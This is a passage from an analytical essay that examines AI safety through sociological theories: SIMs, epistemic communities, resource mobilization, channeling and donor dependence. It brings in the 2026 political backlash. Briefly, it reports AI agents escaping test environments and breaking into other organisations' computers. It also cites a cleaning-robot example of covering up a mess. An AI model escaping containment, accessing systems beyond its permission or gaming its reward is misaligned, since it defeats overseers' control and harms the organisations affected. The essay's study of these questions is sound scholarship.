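There are some better signs of coordination. The memo about an "AI-doom pipeline" that circulated in the White House shows that at least one political adviser was preparing arguments for officials. Some of the language also spread from one critic to another. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quotes David Sacks dismissing Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", and the same words appear in The Dossier's article. Sacks may have been quoting an article he liked, as people on every side of politics do.

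Most of the campaign was open. In mid-September the Pentagon posted its slogan against effective altruism from an official account, and the White House reposted it. According to Nolan and Forlini, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Nathan Leamer, who helps to run Leading the Future's advocacy arm, had been just as open months earlier, when he compared Kremer to a French officer who led the storming of the Bastille. These officials and lobbyists were running an elite campaign, but they were not pretending to be the public.

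Transformer identifies Schachtel, the publisher of The Dossier, as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. The Dossier's article accuses Humans First of hiding its sponsors but does not mention this connection. He may have taken the position after the article appeared, but if he already had it, The Dossier was less open with its readers than the Humans First organiser who answered a reporter's question in Manhattan.

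Another critic, Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated. In 2022 the *Washington Post* revealed that Meta was paying Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, partly by placing letters and opinion articles in local newspapers without mentioning Meta's role. That campaign was much closer to astroturf than anything reporters have found at Humans First, though it doesn't show that Meta or anyone else paid for Dobson's post.

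The industry and the administration wrote most of the arguments against AI safety, but many of the people who repeated them believed them. Conservatives had their own reasons to distrust effective altruists, about 70% of whom lean left and some of whom have advocated open borders. Adams and Stewartson would probably have posted without help from the industry. In both the backlash and the alliance it attacked, organised groups amplified opinions that people already held.

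Nolan and Forlini report that public hostility to AI appeared to grow after officials began attacking effective altruism, perhaps because people who had never heard of the movement learned from their own government that some people thought AI might kill them.

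## Can it be a movement and a science at once?

A group can be a movement and a science at once, and social scientists have two concepts for such cases. A scientific/intellectual movement is an organised effort to change what researchers study or believe, which describes well how AI safety entered machine learning. An epistemic community is an influential network of experts, the kind that Ahmed and colleagues see in AI safety. This second concept fits the people who advise governments on AI better than it fits AI safety as a whole, and neither concept fits PauseAI well.

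### Movements inside science

Scholars who want to change their discipline do many of the things that protesters do, such as recruiting, raising money and finding allies. Frickel and Gross (2005) built *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* on this similarity. They define a scientific/intellectual movement, or SIM, as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. If nobody resists, the researchers are doing what Kuhn called normal science and don't need a movement.

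A SIM has a fairly coherent programme, and its members know what it is. They have to coordinate, so one person working alone is not a SIM. Their work is political even if they never talk to a politician, because their success would move jobs, money and attention from one group of scholars to another. A SIM is also temporary. It may die out, or succeed and become an ordinary part of the discipline.

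*R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, lists several ways scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs) differ from social movements. SIMs are much smaller, and most people never notice the changes they seek. Their members risk their reputations rather than prison, and their leaders tend to come from the top of the profession.

### Genetic toxicology

Frickel's main example is genetic toxicology, the study of chemicals that damage genes. His book *Chemical Consequences* (2004) describes how the field arose. By the 1960s geneticists knew that some chemicals cause mutations, but the toxicologists who tested new products rarely checked for them, so a pesticide could pass every required test and still harm the children of people exposed to it.

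In 1969 Alexander Hollaender, who had long run the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, founded the Environmental Mutagen Society with colleagues including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. The society held conferences and training workshops, and an information centre at Oak Ridge collected the scattered research on mutagens. Its leaders wanted to change how governments regulated chemicals, but they presented the society as a scientific body, not a pressure group.

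A cheap test developed by Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, helped them. It uses bacteria that cannot grow without a particular nutrient. If a chemical mutates the bacteria, some regain the ability to grow without it, and a technician can count the colonies about two days later. In 1977 Ames and Arlene Blum reported that a flame retardant in children's pyjamas caused mutations, and American regulators banned it from children's nightwear that year.

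Like AI safety, genetic toxicology began with experts who feared for future generations and thought a neighbouring profession was ignoring the danger. But its founders already had laboratories and senior posts, and any competent laboratory could repeat the Ames test. The test could also produce results that weakened the case of the people who relied on it. Ames later argued that the public worried too much about synthetic chemicals, partly because many natural chemicals in food also caused mutations. AI safety has no test as cheap and as widely accepted.

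### The four propositions

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs) emerge and succeed. One is that a SIM is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. A professor with a secure job usually risks less by annoying colleagues than a doctoral student does.

Stuart Russell is the obvious example in AI safety. He co-wrote the standard AI textbook and then argued that his field had the wrong goal, because a machine that perfectly pursues a fixed objective is dangerous if its designers left something out. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as wanting to move from merely optimal systems to "provably beneficial" ones, and names Russell and Bostrom as high-profile endorsers of a still "nascent research community". But MIRI had been worrying about AI for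 more than ten years when Russell founded his centre at Berkeley in 2016. Its founder, Yudkowsky, never went to university and so had no academic reputation to lose. The proposition therefore explains why machine learning researchers began to listen better than how AI safety began.

The next proposition is that SIMs do better when they have access to resources such as jobs, money, prestige and rare equipment. According to Transformer, DeepMind in the early 2010s gave people who wanted to study alignment more money, time and prestige than a university could. Companies' advantage has since grown, because training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Frickel and Gross expected a successful SIM to end up with secure university posts. Many AI safety researchers instead work at companies, where jobs pay better but are less secure for anyone whose findings might hurt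 sales. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI until 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure there, but that such insulation is probably harder to maintain now.

A SIM also needs places where its members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. In most disciplines, these are laboratories, graduate departments and conferences. AI safety had few of them, so its members built substitutes such as the mentoring programme MATS. A more unusual recruiting tool is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including this one, with influencing their decision to join. Its readers could find each other on LessWrong, which made sustained contact possible.

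The last proposition, on framing, is that a SIM succeeds if its members present their ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the field. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues did this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot whose designers need to reward it for a tidy room without teaching it to knock over a vase in its way or cover up a mess instead of removing it. Engineers who thought of themselves as practical could work on these problems without having any opinion about human extinction, a subject that put many of their colleagues off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares those colleagues' suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

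Three of the four propositions therefore fit AI safety well, but they would fit many other groups too. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that Frickel and Gross offer only some generalisations about what helps or hinders a SIM, not a general theory. They say little about how particular institutions and networks bring about a particular change. The blog post also suggests that the approach to social science it favours, the search for "social mechanisms", could be an emerging SIM. If a few philosophers who favour one method can count as a SIM, we learn little about AI safety just from calling it one. It is also hard to tell whether resources make a SIM succeed or success attracts the resources.

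### An interview in July 2014

At least one person in AI safety knew this theory well. In July 2014 Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel for its website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser 2014). He summarised the theory, including all four propositions, then asked who, apart from other sociologists, might use such research to solve real-world problems.

Frickel replied that the theory could serve as "something like a recipe" for experts who want to change science, although it was "still under development". He thought the most obvious users would be academics who wanted to redirect research in their own field. He said that ideas win because their champions build networks and alliances, that good data is not enough, and that scientists are largely mistaken in liking to believe that the best new ideas drive science. Neither man mentioned AI. Frickel's example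 was climate change, where he said the deniers understood the need to organise before the scientists did.

Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy the following year and later ran its grants for AI governance. In 2017 he published case studies for the organisation on how other fields had grown in their early years. Before he helped decide which AI organisations got money, he had studied how intellectual movements win and had wanted to know if anyone could use the research. This suggests that field-building in AI safety was deliberate and that some of the people doing it had looked to sociology for lessons.

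The interview does not prove that anyone followed Frickel's recipe. It was one of dozens that Muehlhauser published at MIRI, many of them on technical subjects such as how to prove that software is reliable. A grantmaker who had never heard of Frickel would probably also have paid for jobs, training programmes and conferences, since people normally build fields that way. Deliberate organising does not make the ideas wrong, either. Hollaender also organised deliberately, and the flame retardant did cause mutations.

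If grantmakers did use the theory, however, AI safety is a poor test of part of it. Donors would have funded places for AI safety to recruit because they had read that a SIM needs them, so the existence of those places would not be evidence that SIMs usually find such places by themselves.

### Experts whom governments consult

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave the standard definition of an epistemic community in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. Members of such a community have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a set of policy problems to which they apply their knowledge. For example, a group of atmospheric scientists wanted to protect the ozone layer, believed that certain industrial gases were destroying it, agreed on how to check this, and pressed governments to ban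 the gases.

Haas tried to explain how governments decide what they want. When a problem is new and technical, politicians may not know which policy would serve their country, or even their own careers. After a shock, they turn to experts, who tell them what is happening and which options are realistic. Some experts then take jobs in government agencies, so their influence outlasts the crisis.

Haas treats epistemic communities as different from both movements and disciplines, not as a mixture of the two. Members of a social movement or interest group share values but may disagree about causes, while members of a discipline share beliefs about causes but not values. Economists as a whole are a profession, but a school of economists who promote particular policies may be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, machine learning is a discipline, and a group within it that wants governments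 to test dangerous models could be an epistemic community.

Haas also offers a way to tell epistemic communities from interest groups. If new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group such as a lobby, which has a fixed agenda, would carry on. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, similarly says that epistemic communities lose their authority with officials if their policy goals don't come from their expertise.

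Haas says that epistemic communities produce agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true, and that his approach is about their influence rather than whether their advice is correct. Calling AI safety an epistemic community therefore does not imply that its experts are right.

### The missile treaty

The standard example is the group of American scientists and strategists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In the 1950s and 1960s they developed the idea, which many people found perverse, that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. If one country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival can no longer be sure of striking back. The rival will then build more missiles, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire first.

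Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces this idea from the experts to the American government, which used it as a basis for negotiations, and then to the Soviet Union. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, had helped run a government study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack, and it convinced him that such protection was not feasible. Many senior officers thought the new theories odd, but in the resulting treaty each superpower agreed to defend no more than two sites.

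The experts' influence is uncertain. Western and Soviet scientists discussed missile defence at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that any effect these talks had was helpful, but that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not depend on them. Ordinary bargaining might have led to similar limits. Missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, so both governments had a reason to limit them regardless of the theory.

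People in AI safety have long taken an interest in this case, which resembles their own situation in two ways. First, the arms controllers disagreed among themselves. Adler describes them as several factions with enough in common to oppose their rivals, so an epistemic community does not need complete agreement. Second, a mass movement, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), sometimes came to their aid, although its vision of peace was radically different from theirs.

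The public played a larger part in limiting missile defence than is usually acknowledged. In the late 1960s the army planned to put defensive missiles near cities such as Chicago, Boston and Seattle. Residents did not want nuclear warheads nearby, and physicists from Argonne National Laboratory helped those around Chicago make their case. In 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, and that summer the programme survived in the Senate only on a tied vote. Most residents were not worried about deterrence theory, just as most people who oppose a data centre are not worried about misaligned AI. But their protests made missile defence harder to support politically, and so easier to give up in negotiations.

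### Ahmed and colleagues on AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang published the main study of AI safety as an epistemic community in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed presented the research at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. The researchers asked how people in AI safety create and maintain their community through social, intellectual and organisational habits, and examined four areas where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

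The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about how AI will shape the future. These influence her choice of career, and she joins a company that builds language models. One day she realises that the community that shaped her decisions is also shaping what journalists and politicians think about AI.

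Each of the four sites does something different for the community. Career advisers guide people who want to do good into jobs in AI. Forecasters turn worries into dates and probabilities, which sound more like expert knowledge, and researchers turn them into technical problems. Prize competitions attract newcomers and show them which questions the sponsors think are important. In September 2022, for example, two months before it collapsed with FTX, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the danger from AI. The offer was unusually generous to critics, but they had to persuade people who already had detailed views.

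Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study threats to human survival, have merged into one coherent community. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and can influence the debate about AI from all of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also cites the study's warnings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. Navaie's proposed code is partly a response to these warnings. He thinks a community can remain close-knit if outsiders can check and challenge its claims.

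The study explains convincingly how someone comes to hold these views and find work that suits them. It gives weaker evidence that the community is unusual, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. AI ethicists also have preferred conferences, a shared vocabulary and friends who review their papers. The study describes how ideas reach officials but does not measure what officials did with them. Some of it is also out of date. *Studying People to Study AI* says that AI safety has since responded to criticism by doing more work on governance and on the safety of whole systems, including the people and institutions around a model.

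Ahmed and colleagues also define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does. They require it to have clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, but they do not require outsiders to recognise its expertise or its members to agree on a policy. A school of astrologers whose expertise outsiders don't recognise could meet their definition but not Haas's.

### Belfield on AI researchers

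Four years earlier, in *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) had applied the same concept to a much larger group. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he knew AI safety from the inside. His "AI community" included researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers. Between 2013 and 2019 they campaigned against autonomous weapons, promoted safe and ethical AI, and organised against their own employers. In 2018, for example, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it.

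Belfield assessed the AI community against Cross's five conditions for an epistemic community to be persuasive. The issue should be uncertain and prominent. The experts should have access to decision-makers, have respected data, and get involved early, while officials still regard the matter as technical. They should also be more united and credible than their rivals. Belfield thought the AI community met most of these conditions, but that its opportunity for influence might shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and AI became more political.

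This was a good forecast. By 2026 AI was more prominent than ever, and researchers had much better data on what models could do. But AI was no longer a quiet technical matter. When a president calls the fear of AI a hoax and the Pentagon posts slogans against effective altruism, an expert's advice sounds to many officials like one side's opinion. The experts are also less united than in 2015, when more than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. It is much harder to agree on whether to pause AI than on the general aim of making it safe.

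Belfield also attributed the community's successes to how badly companies needed its members. AI specialists were scarce, and some with little experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, so employers could not easily ignore them. Google's managers may have given up Project Maven out of fear of losing staff rather than respect for their expertise. Such bargaining power could also explain why AI companies put up with safety researchers who criticise them. That power may weaken as AI does more of the companies' research.

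Belfield and Ahmed therefore use the term "epistemic community" for groups with different members. Belfield includes the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, while Ahmed and colleagues treat AI ethics as a separate community. An interpretability researcher at Google who had signed the Maven letter might belong to both Belfield's community and Ahmed's, while a critic of facial recognition might belong only to Belfield's.

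### Do the hybrid labels explain anything?

Both concepts fit AI safety imperfectly because it began largely outside universities, its experts disagree about basic questions, and some of its members now want mass support.

AI safety's origins are a greater problem for the theory of SIMs. Frickel and Gross mainly had in mind scholars who rebel within their own discipline, whereas MIRI's founders were outsiders to machine learning. Other sociologists have since adapted the theory. Frickel told Muehlhauser about Mikaila Arthur's work on how social movements outside the universities change what academics study, as the women's movement did when it helped to create women's studies. AI safety followed a similar route, except that a few writers and donors started it rather than a mass movement. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires recognised expertise, though not university posts.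 MIRI had little such expertise in 2005, but AI safety had a great deal by 2023, when Hinton and Bengio put their names to the warnings. So AI safety had ideas and supporters long before it could meet Haas's definition.

The disagreements matter more for Haas's concept. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, all of whom took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. They still disagreed about questions such as whether human-level AI requires major new breakthroughs. The interviews were loose and not a representative survey, but a sample of people who already accept the danger should, if anything, understate the disagreement. Adler's factions also disagreed and still succeeded, but they had one concrete proposal, which was to limit missile defences. AI safety has no proposal that its factions support as firmly. Some want licences, some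 want a pause, and others want better tests.

Parts of AI safety do meet Haas's criteria for an epistemic community. The people who test models for dangerous abilities mostly agree on which abilities matter and how to look for them. They also mostly agree that governments should test models before release. Many of them work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which fits his point that experts gain lasting influence by joining government agencies.

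Seeking mass support creates a conflict of roles, because a campaigner's authority depends on seeming certain and an expert's on seeming ready to change her mind. The arms controllers avoided much of this conflict because SANE did most of the marching, and officials could tell the two groups apart. AI safety's experts and campaigners are harder to tell apart. Soares, for example, runs a research institute, wrote a popular book about extinction and spoke at Stop the AI Race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that technical experts raised the alarm before anyone had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action, and that the attack on Sam Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result.

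A hybrid label explains something only if it leads us to expect events that "movement" and "field" do not. The idea of a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM) does this, because it implies that the movement inside machine learning should fade as other researchers stop resisting it. This seems to be happening. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and choosing it is much less risky for a student than it was in 2010. If the theory is right, more and more safety researchers will think of themselves as ordinary scientists, which would leave campaigners with fewer allies in the laboratories even if the danger were growing.

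Haas's concept also has an implication that nobody has been able to test properly yet. If AI systems became far more capable over the next few years and showed no sign of deceiving or resisting people, an epistemic community would change its advice, while a movement or a lobby would look for a new reason to want the same laws. So far, mostly the opposite has happened. AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, much as safety researchers had warned, so the researchers have had little reason to withdraw from the debate.

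## Which theory goes with which label, and what does each predict?

Calling AI safety a movement, a lobby or a field means choosing a theory of how it grows. Theories of movements explain how people without power organise, theories of lobbying explain how groups influence officials, and theories of science explain how researchers persuade other researchers. The theories differ most on what donors' money does, and so on what would happen if donations stopped.

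### Resource mobilization

Until the 1970s most American sociologists explained social movements by grievances. In their view, people suffered, came to share an explanation of their suffering, and then protested. But several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they protested. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, therefore assumed that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement. They argued that whether discontent gets organised depends on resources, above all money and labour.

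One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. The bill was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that old people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group that trade unions had created then organised old people to support the bill. Old people needed money for doctors, but that need had not produced an organisation by itself.

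McCarthy and Zald define a social movement as a set of opinions in favour of change, and treat the organisations that pursue the change separately. By this definition, the Americans who tell pollsters that AI should slow down are a movement even if none of them ever acts on that opinion. This definition is much easier to meet than Diani's or Tilly's.

"Conscience constituents" are people who support a cause without benefiting directly, such as the white northerners who gave money to the civil rights movement. They often have more to give, but they care about many causes and may move on to another. A group that has no other supporters also struggles to show that it speaks for the people it wants to help. AI safety donors only partly fit the definition. If AI might kill everyone, they would benefit from preventing that too, but longtermists also give on behalf of people who have not been born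 and can never join the movement.

*The Trend of Social Movements in America* (McCarthy and Zald, 1973) describes "professional" social movements. These have full-time leaders, money from outside the aggrieved group, and few members or members only on paper, yet they try to give the impression of speaking for a large constituency. The Center for AI Safety has most of these features, while PauseAI, with its volunteer chapters, has few.

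McCarthy and Zald admitted that American conservatives had long used a similar argument to dismiss protesters as tools of "outside agitators". They thought the argument held "more than a kernel of validity", but they did not conclude that the grievances were false. Today's critics who speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" repeat the point about money without that qualification.

The 1977 article also makes predictions that one can check against AI safety:

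- Richer organisations hire more professional staff.
- Older organisations survive a slump better than new ones.
- As more groups compete for the same supporters, new ones choose narrower goals and strategies.
- A group grows faster by recruiting existing organisations than by finding individuals one at a time.

The last two predictions fit well. Stop AI specialises in civil disobedience, and Humans First focuses on conservatives. The Future of Life Institute brought together unions and churches within months, while Humans in Control was still looking for most of its volunteers.

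Money does not fully explain why movements succeed, however. In the 1960s two unions tried to organise California's farm workers, and the poorer one, the United Farm Workers, succeeded. In a study summarised in *Soc 924*, a reading list for sociology students, Marshall Ganz attributes this to the union's leaders, who had better information and stronger motivation and so chose better strategies.

### Political process and framing

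The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society treats political process theory as a second version of resource mobilization, in which the crucial resources come from ordinary people rather than rich sponsors. The sociologist Doug McAdam developed it in a 1982 book on the civil rights movement.

According to this theory, a movement needs an opportunity, an organisation and a shared belief that action will work. The opportunity comes when something weakens the existing political order. For example, in the first half of the twentieth century millions of black southerners moved north, where they could vote, so presidents began to need their support. Black churches and colleges supplied the organisation. People also had to believe that segregation was an injustice they could end.

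In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, McAdam (1999) criticised how he and others had used the theory. They had paid too much attention to opportunities and too little to threats, which can also make people act. They had also written as if political change automatically produced protest, when people first have to interpret the change. Saying that the civil rights movement grew out of black churches was not enough either, because ministers and congregations had to decide that protest was a church's business.

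Churches in Manhattan and Richmond have hosted town halls and meetings against AI, and church leaders have signed the Pro-Human declaration. If McAdam is right, hosting meetings matters less than whether congregations come to regard AI as their own concern.

A weakness of the theory is that almost anything can count as an opportunity once a movement has appeared. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) repeat a warning that the concept could become a "sponge" that soaks up everything around a movement. For example, the defeat of the ban on state AI laws could count as an opportunity, but so could its passage, because that would have angered people. To test the theory, researchers have to say beforehand which events should lead to more protest.

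Framing is the part of the theory that deals with interpretation. In the 1980s David Snow and Robert Benford argued that organisers must say what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act. AI safety's early writers did the first of these thoroughly, but their remedy was technical research, which left most readers with nothing to do. Campos and Schiff describe this mistake.

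McAdam adds that people need both anger and hope. Someone who is told that AI will probably kill everyone may be frightened without being angry at anybody, and may not see how a march would help. Framing theory therefore predicts that AI safety will recruit more people through campaigns about data centres and children's chatbots than through warnings of extinction, because residents and parents can blame someone and expect to win something.

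### Interest groups and elites

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest often don't organise when something threatens it, although older theories of interest groups assumed they would. If a campaign makes AI safer, everybody benefits, including people who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Five AI companies with billions of dollars at stake can organise much more easily than 200 million mildly worried citizens.

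Olson also described an exception: one member of a group may want something so much that he will pay for it alone. A billionaire who thinks AI might kill his family fits this description. In the 1980s the political scientist Jack Walker found that most American citizens' groups had begun with money from an outside patron.

Elite theorists doubt that competition between groups matters much. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of American corporations, the armed forces and the government came from similar backgrounds, moved between each other's institutions, and made the most important decisions. On this view, AI safety's influence comes from the friendships and careers that connect donors, company executives and officials.

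The best-known modern evidence comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who in 2014 compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions with the views of different groups. They found that rich people and business lobbies had substantial independent influence and that average citizens had almost none. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, which leaves few cases that could show whose views prevailed.

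### Channeling

Sociologists call it "channeling" when donors steer a movement towards moderate, professional forms of action. Donors can do this without giving orders. For example, a movement will soon have more lawyers if foundations pay for lawyers but not for sit-ins.

The classic study is Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert's *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides by the sociologist Pamela Oliver, explains that Jenkins and Eckert combined newspaper records of civil rights protests with data on grants to the movement's organisations. They wanted to know whether outside money had started the movement, and whether that money later tamed it.

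Jenkins and Eckert found that outside money followed protest. Most of the money went to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and funding fell after 1973, once the disruption had died down. The grants channeled organisations towards moderation, but only to a limited extent. Some donors knowingly supported militant groups, apparently because they wanted to help them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from the more radical "Black Power" agenda.

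Militants may even have helped moderates raise money. Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights groups received more funding as other groups became more radical. Leicht fears the opposite for AI safety, but the civil rights movement had far more supporters, and its donors had more reason to fear what might happen if the moderates failed.

Megan Ming Francis makes a stronger claim about donors in *The Price of Civil Rights*. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaigned against lynching and mob violence in its early years, and Francis argues that its biggest funder, the Garland Fund, helped turn it towards lawsuits over education. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, pairs her work with Erica Kohl-Arenas's finding that foundations repeatedly encouraged California's farm workers to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics.

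In AI safety, large donors came before public protests, the reverse of the order Jenkins and Eckert found. The donors arrived around 2015 and protests began in earnest in 2023, so the donors cannot have been reacting to the protests. If they channelled AI safety, they did so mainly by deciding which organisations would exist. This is harder to detect, because there was no earlier, more radical movement to compare with the one they funded.

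### The predictions side by side

The last two rows of the table cover Frickel and Gross's theory and Haas's theory. Kuhn would add that a convincing achievement causes a field to mature, and Bourdieu would add that money can get a researcher a post but not the respect of rivals.

| Theory | Who joins first | What money does | What triggers growth | Which tactics people choose | What counts as success |
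|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource mobilization | Organisers and sympathisers with money or free time | Makes organised action possible | More spare money and time | Those the staff can run and supporters will fund | Organisations that last and win changes |
| Political process | People who already know each other through churches, unions or friends | Follows protest and helps to sustain it | A new opportunity or threat | Protest, because they lack access | Concessions and a regular say in politics |
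| Framing | People whose existing worries match the message | Spreads the message | A message that arouses anger and hope | Those that dramatise the problem | The public accepts the movement's account of the problem |
| Interest-group theory | Those with the most at stake, or a patron | Pays for staff and information | A threat to the group's interests | Lobbying and campaign spending | A favourable law |
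| Elite theory | Rich and well-connected people | Buys access | Agreement among the powerful | Private persuasion | Policy follows elite wishes |
| Channeling | Protesters, with donors following | Rewards moderation | Protest that donors notice | Increasingly lawsuits, research and lobbying | Secure organisations, perhaps with tamer demands |
| Scientific/intellectual movement | Respected researchers with complaints | Pays for jobs, equipment and places to recruit | Ideas presented to suit the discipline | Papers, training and conferences | The work becomes normal science |
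| Epistemic community | Recognised experts | Pays for research and posts near government | A shock that leaves officials uncertain | Advice to officials | Officials adopt the experts' view |

The theories' predictions about who joins first are the easiest to check. AI safety began with a few writers and a donor, as resource mobilization and interest-group theory predict. The campaigns against data centres began with local residents, which fits political process theory better. A theory can therefore fit one part of the opposition to AI but not another.

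### If the largest donor stopped giving

Every theory in the table predicts that some non-profits would lay people off if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety tomorrow and cancelled the grants it had already promised. The theories differ on what would be left a year later.

*Resource mobilization* predicts the widest damage. Independent research groups and training programmes would shrink, and policy organisations would lose staff. Protest groups that rely on volunteers would lose little money directly, but larger organisations would start competing with them for the remaining donors. Older groups with several sources of income would do best.

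*Political process theory* predicts much less change in protest, because the neighbours, churches, unions and threat would all remain. If AI agents kept breaking into other people's computers, protests might grow even while research institutes closed. Policy staff would lose jobs, though those who remained might gain influence if protests grew. The theory predicts little about research, except that laid-off researchers might join the campaigners.

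*Framing theory* predicts that researchers would describe their work as cybersecurity or reliability to attract new funders, and that policy staff would talk more about children and jobs. Protest groups would also find it easier to answer the charge that a billionaire was behind AI safety.

*Interest-group theory* predicts that a loss of funding would hurt policy staff most. Everyone who wants safer AI would hope that somebody else would replace the money, while AI companies would keep lobbying. Research that companies need for their products would continue, and protest groups would survive only if they gave members something in return, such as friendship.

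*Elite theory* predicts that other rich people would replace the old donor. Research would continue with new funders, and policy fellows would keep their positions in congressional offices. Protest groups would remain poor because the new donors would move in the same circles as the old one.

The *channeling* thesis predicts that protest groups would become bolder, because they would have less reason to look respectable to a grantmaker. Policy groups would shrink, and some of their former staff might turn to protest. Researchers would be freer to choose their questions but would have less money to answer them. Jenkins and Eckert found that grants had not diverted the militants, so groups that were already radical should change little.

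According to the *theories of science*, the outcome depends on how far other institutions have accepted the work. Safety researchers at universities, companies and government institutes would mostly keep their jobs. Losing training programmes would do more harm, but much of it would appear only later, when fewer newcomers applied for posts. Officials would still consult recognised experts, so policy advice would survive better inside government than in think tanks. These theories predict nothing in particular for protest groups.

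The protest groups would therefore provide the most useful test. If they grew while policy groups shrank, political process theory or channeling would look better than resource mobilization. If a new patron replaced most of the money within months, elite theory would look best. A serious AI accident during the year would make this test unreliable, because protest would probably grow whatever the donor did.

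Policy groups seem the most exposed, since companies already pay for much of the research and volunteers do much of the protesting. Losing these groups could also hurt the protesters. Olzak and Ryo found in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* that a wider variety of goals increased protest, while a wider variety of tactics made the desired policies more likely. If they are right, losing the policy groups could lead to fewer AI safety laws even as protests become livelier.

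### Social Change Lab's five ingredients

Social Change Lab applied movement theory to AI in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. The article lists five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and political opportunities. It concludes that AI had produced scattered resistance, such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023, but no movement. People were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", and no disaster had yet brought them together.

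The judgement about grievances was soon out of date. By the following spring AI was unpopular with American voters, and residents were fighting data centres in many states. A trigger came in September 2026, with a resignation from Anthropic during a series of cyberattacks. It differed somewhat from the article's examples, which included a failed autonomous weapon, mass unemployment and a huge data breach. But the article was right that a trigger mostly amplifies existing groups. Most of the alliance that gave Jacob Coxon a platform had signed its declaration six months earlier.

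The other ingredients are still uneven. No campaigner is as closely identified with AI as Greta Thunberg is with climate change, though a single figurehead might not help a cause that appeals to both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Grassroots groups are still short of money. Political opportunities have improved, since politicians of both parties now want to be seen opposing AI companies and the industry's campaign groups did badly in the midterms.

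By November 2026 most of the ingredients were therefore present to some degree, but AI safety's own protests still drew a few hundred people at most. Organisers may simply have needed more than eleven weeks. The list may also give too little weight to networks, which McAdam emphasises. It mentions them briefly, under resources, but angry people with a leader and a budget may still stay at home if nobody they know asks them to come. The list also doesn't specify how much grievance or money is enough, so Social Change Lab could use it to explain either a mass movement in 2027 or the lack of one.

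### Burstein's challenge

Paul Burstein, an American sociologist, thinks that social movement organisations and interest groups are the same kind of thing. He makes the case in a chapter of *How Social Movements Matter* (1999), a book edited by Marco Giugni, Doug McAdam and Charles Tilly.

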